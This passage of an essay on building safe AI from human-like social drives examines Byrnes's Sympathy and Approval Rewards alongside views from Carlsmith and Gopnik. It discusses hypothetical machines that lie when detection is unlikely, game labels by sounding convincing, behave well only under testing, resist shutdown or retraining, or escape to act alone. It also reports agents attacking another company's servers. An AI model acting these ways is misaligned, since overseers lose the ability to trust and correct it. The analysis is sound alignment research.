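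Defenders of the proposal reply that a mother will not swap her baby for a cuter one. She is attached to that child, no longer to the cues that first prompted the attachment, much as a gosling keeps following the object on which it imprinted. The reply is good but incomplete, because people can be just as devoted to a pet, and some spend enormous sums to keep one alive. Attachment keeps a drive on its target but does not ensure that the target was the right one. A machine would have to meet people first and recognise them correctly, and it would also have to extend its concern to people born later.

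Convincing care is hard to study in simulation because it takes intelligence. A mother duck will confront a much larger animal to defend her ducklings, but then lead them across a drain cover and lose several through the gaps. If a simulated mother has to be nearly as intelligent as a person before its care is worth studying, the researchers will have built a dangerous machine before they learn how to make one safe. They would also need to check that it isn't helping only out of self-interest. Parents and their adult children have many selfish reasons to cooperate, so one suggested test is to change which of them holds power in the simulation and see whether the stronger one turns on the other.

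One critic asked why the proposal copies a parent when people also help their friends. A good friend wants someone to do well but doesn't expect to decide what they eat or when they go to bed. Friendship would be a better model for a machine that lives among adults, but friends are usually about equal in power, and people have much less experience of friendship with something far stronger than themselves.

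## What changes when the learner is not a human child

Even if infants have innate social drives that help make most children kind, and engineers learn to write those drives in code, a machine with the same drives might not become kind. Children's kindness may also depend on their circumstances, which a machine might not share.

A child starts out helpless, so it needs people long before it understands what they are, and for years it can't get far by defying them. A machine gets its electricity whether or not it cares about anyone. A child also grows up among other children about as strong as itself, who hit back, tell an adult or refuse to play, and who become strong enough to do serious harm at about the same age.

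Machines may also think at a different speed from children. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a hypothetical machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person. The mothers that Gros-Louis and colleagues studied answered most of their infants' sounds within two seconds. To that machine, a two-second wait would be like more than three minutes, and a carer's night of sleep would be like a month alone. A contingency detector set to an infant's timing would register the carer as absent. Designers could slow the machine down while it grew up, but a company racing its competitors would be tempted not to.

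Byrnes starts from people despite these differences, because if people can bring about a good future, a machine that resembles them closely enough should be able to as well. If people can't, he thinks we are doomed whatever engineers do. But people have mostly achieved good things in large groups, whose members could restrain one another, so his argument is less reassuring about a single machine that nobody can restrain.

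### Whom the machine would care about

A *moral circle* is the set of beings whose welfare someone cares about. Byrnes worries that a machine could draw this circle too narrowly and treat people as most of us treat bacteria. The machine could also draw the circle too widely and spend resources that people need on the comfort of teddy bears. Human instincts reliably include family members and leave out bacteria, but people disagree about the cases in between, and some care about the feelings of flies.

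The circle of those a person cares about also changes during their life. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post or making friends with people who love bees. People can also narrow the circle for convenience, as when someone stops thinking about a friend's pain because the thought is unpleasant. Similarly, a machine that ran a hospital could reduce its penalty for seeing patients in pain by relieving the pain or by looking only at their charts.

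Byrnes speculates that before a transition he places around 1300–800 BC, lifelike images seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, a change in culture can end a social response to statues without any change in the genes.

Tuning the machine's detectors to people, as Byrnes proposes, is a sensible starting point, but the set of beings the machine responds to socially could still change later. The tuning may also exclude people Byrnes wants to include. He hopes that anyone who wishes to live on as a computer upload will be able to, and an upload might have no face or voice to detect.

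### Honesty without the risk of getting caught

Approval Reward may keep people honest only because other people might catch them lying. Byrnes explores this worry through a debate between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed.

The risk of being caught in a lie might be too small to matter to a machine much cleverer than the people around it. If the machine put that risk at one in a thousand, even a penalty 500 times as large as the gain from the lie would not deter it.

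The optimist replies that pride works even when the audience is imaginary, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them. Byrnes also reexamines his own honesty. He dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it, as long as he is confident he is right. He concludes that his real fear is of failing to be honest and correct, in which case he loses some pride when he lies, whether or not anyone finds out.

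One man's introspection is weak evidence, and the pessimist can also reply that people's pride may need occasional contact with real approval and disapproval to stay healthy. People often go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he thinks Lee stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. But Lee's power was not absolute, as Byrnes acknowledges, and a superintelligent machine's might be. If people do need such contact, Byrnes hopes that engineers could find out why and adjust the machine so that it doesn't need it.

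He comes to believe that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. Fear of getting caught does not survive it, because a machine that has no other reason to behave will wait to misbehave until it has a really good plan.

### Two rewards in the right proportion

Byrnes wants each reward to restrain the other. Sympathy Reward alone could lead a machine to force pleasure on people and even replace them with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Approval Reward alone could lead it to brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more intensely than any human now can.

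Byrnes argues that a strong enough Sympathy Reward overwhelms every other motive and a weak enough one has no effect, so some strength in between should matter without overwhelming the rest. The pessimist in his discussion objects that this argument isn't conclusive and doesn't tell anyone what the right setting is.

A balance of pride and sympathy that works for a small group may also fail for a large one. Suppose the machine loses 10 points of pride when it forces pleasure on people, however many there are, and gains 1 point of sympathy for each person it makes blissful. It will respect the wishes of a family of five but override those of a town of a thousand. To prevent this, the loss of pride would have to grow with the number of people whose wishes the machine overrides.

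The machine might also reach the same end without breaking a norm, by gradually changing the norms until people accept a life of permanent pleasure. Byrnes's optimist answers that a machine that cared about its own conduct would notice that it was changing people's views and disapprove. A single powerful machine could plan ahead, unlike human culture, which drifts because nobody is in charge of it. Byrnes now thinks this failure is possible but not inevitable. His optimist adds that ordinary people don't push others into pleasure machines against their will, though his pessimist suspects humanity might get there eventually.

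### What to leave out and what to add

Designers could leave out the rewards for harming and annoying enemies by keeping the friendship score in Byrnes's formula above zero. The machine could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims. Byrnes also sees no use for the drives behind play, loneliness, lust and the wish to be feared. Unlike Hinton, who proposes giving machines maternal instincts, he would leave out love as a separate drive, because he thinks it works on much the same engineering principles as the two rewards he already has.

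If designers leave spite out of a machine that copies the brain, the machine might not recognise spite in people. One suggestion is to give the machine a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or to find another way for it to recognise emotions.

The drive Byrnes most wants to add is a nonsocial one, the dislike of confusion, from which he hopes pride in honesty would grow. This dislike wouldn't make a machine safe by itself, because any machine that pursues goals will learn to avoid confusion when it gets in the way. He wants the pride because of the job he has in mind for his machine, which is to read everything, work out how to protect the world from someone else's dangerous superintelligence, and tell people about their options.

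Pride in being helpful would not suit a machine whose job requires it to press disagreements. Most people don't consider that kind, so a machine that took pride in kindness or helpfulness as people usually understand them would drift into sycophancy, while one that took pride in getting things right would keep arguing. Byrnes still wants the machine to care about real people's approval, which he thinks brings respect for fairness and democracy along with the temptation to flatter.

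Building a stubborn adviser has obvious problems. Stubborn truth-seekers disagree with one another, so the machine could be sincere and wrong. If it is right, people may ignore it. If it cares a great deal about the future, being ignored gives it a reason to escape and act on its own. Byrnes hopes it could care about the future without trying to seize control of it, as some people do. Although this is his favourite plan, he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail.

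### Reactions that go out of date

Any plan of this kind has to give the machine immediate feelings that some things are good and others bad, which Byrnes calls *visceral reactions*. The machine learns them from some source of labels, much as the gosling in his account of imprinting learns what counts as its mother. Byrnes then faces a dilemma over whether this learning should ever stop.

Suppose a panel of people labels the machine's statements as honest or dishonest. While the machine talks about things the panel can check, the labels are mostly right. Later it discusses physics that nobody on the panel understands, and they label a statement honest whenever it sounds convincing. If the machine is still learning from the labels, it learns to sound convincing.

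If the designers stop labelling in the first year, while the labels are still good, the labels can later go out of date, as they could for a machine's concepts of emotion. If the machine comes to think of conversation as a way of steering what people believe, the pattern of thought that once meant "telling someone a falsehood" may rarely become active, even when the machine deceives someone. A gosling, by contrast, can safely stop learning at 16 hours because neither its mother nor its way of thinking about her will change much.

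Designers also face a dilemma over whether to make a machine's values permanent. If they permanently build in the belief that torture is wrong, they prevent later moral progress, and the belief may not hold up because new technology could change what counts as torture. If they leave the belief open to change, they can't predict what values the machine will develop.

Byrnes used to reject each plan in turn because of one side of the dilemma or the other. He now leans towards letting the machine keep learning and leaving its values open to change, because people already live this way and would face the same dilemma without AI. He would also postpone the problem by starting with a machine that only gives advice, which meets fewer strange situations than one that builds new technology, although hard thinking about philosophy could by itself overturn its concepts.

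He also expects the machine to look ahead and protect the values that matter to it, which helps only if those values are good to begin with.

### Whether safe motives need to be human-like

These problems come from trying to give a machine motives like ours. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a safe machine may not need them. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will leave AI systems with strange drives that happened to earn reward. In their view, the world such a system would like best is worthless to people, and a superintelligent system will get it.

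Carlsmith agrees that even a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as possible. But he thinks developers should build a machine that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist being switched off, rather than one they would trust to run the future. The refusal applies to the action itself, whatever its results, just as someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie today even if being honest now will lead them to tell five lies later.

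Refusals like this can still work when the machine's values are somewhat strange. Carlsmith imagines one machine that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second machine is dangerous only if it meets those cases and does something catastrophic in them. Similarly, image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would, but they usually recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph.

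Producing the most catlike image possible is harder than recognising a cat, because searching for an extreme finds the cases where the program's concept of a cat differs from ours. Sympathy Reward poses a similar problem, since it favours as much happiness as possible and so requires a very accurate concept of happiness. Pride in honesty is closer to recognising a cat. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports the part of Byrnes's plan that concerns how the machine behaves, and suggests that the machine's concept of honesty needn't exactly match ours.

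Carlsmith admits that refusals can fail, because a machine with a long-term goal will look for a plan that its rules don't forbid, such as taking over without lying. He points out that this problem would remain even if the machine's ethics were perfectly human. The penalty for breaking a rule also has to be the right size. If a lie loses the machine 3 points of pride but gains it 50, the machine will still lie. If the penalty is infinite, it may say nothing useful in order to avoid any risk of saying something false.

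Human-like motives could make a machine less safe. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. A machine with a human sense of itself might also resist being switched off or retrained, and the pride that Byrnes relies on to keep it honest could strengthen that resistance.

Carlsmith still finds the prospect of superintelligent machines with alien motives extremely frightening. Such motives are harder to predict, and a machine might behave well in tests only to mislead its testers. He wants early AI systems to help researchers find an alternative. He also makes an exception for philosophy, where he argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that resemblance to people is important. This matters for Byrnes's updating dilemma, because deciding what honesty means in a situation nobody foresaw is partly a philosophical problem.

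### Machines that learned from text

Byrnes's machine begins with no concept of a person, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. As Carlsmith points out, the model therefore has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Evolution could not aim our motives directly at spreading our genes, because until recently nobody had that concept, but developers can describe the behaviour they want using concepts the model already has.

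The symbol grounding problem is much less severe for a language model, which doesn't need a crude face detector to find its concept of an unhappy friend. Understanding a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motivations.

He also noted in 2025 that when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, rather than to pursue some alien goal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 seem to fit this pattern, since they were working on a cybersecurity test.

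Human-like motives may even be the default for such models. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, suggests that models may be quite human-like from the start. This would not necessarily be good, because few people would calmly accept being copied thousands of times, tested in secret and rewritten, and a model that had learned to react as people do might not either.

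Byrnes agrees that today's language models are not ruthless by default. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a machine has only two practical ways to find impressive actions. It can search for whatever achieves its goal, or it can imitate skilled people. Searching makes a machine ruthless unless something prevents it, because the search covers every means, including drugging someone to make them happy. He thinks language models get almost all their ability from imitation, and the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless.

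He doesn't expect this to last. He argues that if language models continue to rely on imitation, they will never go far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will become superintelligent first. If developers do take language models that far, he expects they will have to add a powerful search for outcomes, which will make the models ruthless. Either way, someone will need to know how to write a reward function that prevents ruthlessness.

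In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world, to see whether they invent new sciences and industries, as humanity did. He thinks today's models would fail. To succeed, they would have to keep learning, and they would need a reliable way to judge which new ideas were worth keeping. He believes only success in achieving goals could provide one. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would matter less and less.

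A commenter replied that humans would pass this test without becoming ruthless, because they would bring their social instincts into the box. A model that imitated people well enough might bring something similar. Byrnes answered that models can imitate a person who doesn't know a branch of mathematics and a person who has studied it for a month, but not the learning that turns the first into the second.

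Nobody has run an experiment that settles this. The commenter also objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning than when the papers Byrnes relies on were written. Language models have since proved important new theorems, so either imitation can take them further than Byrnes thought or reinforcement learning now contributes more of their ability. The second possibility would be more worrying if Byrnes is right about ruthlessness.

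Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Even if they are right, his warning about reward could apply to language models, because developers increasingly train them by rewarding success.

### Tools and children

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, doubts that today's AI systems are independent minds. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she compares the fear of a superintelligent agent to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which strangers claim to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply the vegetables. The algorithm is the stone, and people supply the rest by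 writing the text and rating the answers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she discusses AI as a tool for passing on what people know. In that respect, AI resembles writing or print.

On this view, asking whether a language model cares about people is like asking whether a library does. The comparison is less apt for agents that work towards a goal for hours and can break into another company's servers than for a model that answers questions.

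*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) adds a third story, about a digital child. Mindscape, a podcast on which Gopnik appeared, summarises her view of real children as that they explore, while adults exploit what they think they already know. According to UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, she also argues that there is no single all-purpose intelligence. If so, a machine could become much better at reaching its goals without becoming any better at exploring like a child or caring like a parent.

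Children can explore safely because adults feed them and keep them away from the stove. Adults can let them explore because a small child's experiments rarely do much damage. A three-year-old who tries lying usually does it badly, for example by denying she ate chocolate that is still on her face, so she learns that lying doesn't work very well. A machine that was already cleverer than its carers when it first tried lying might get away with it and learn that lying works.
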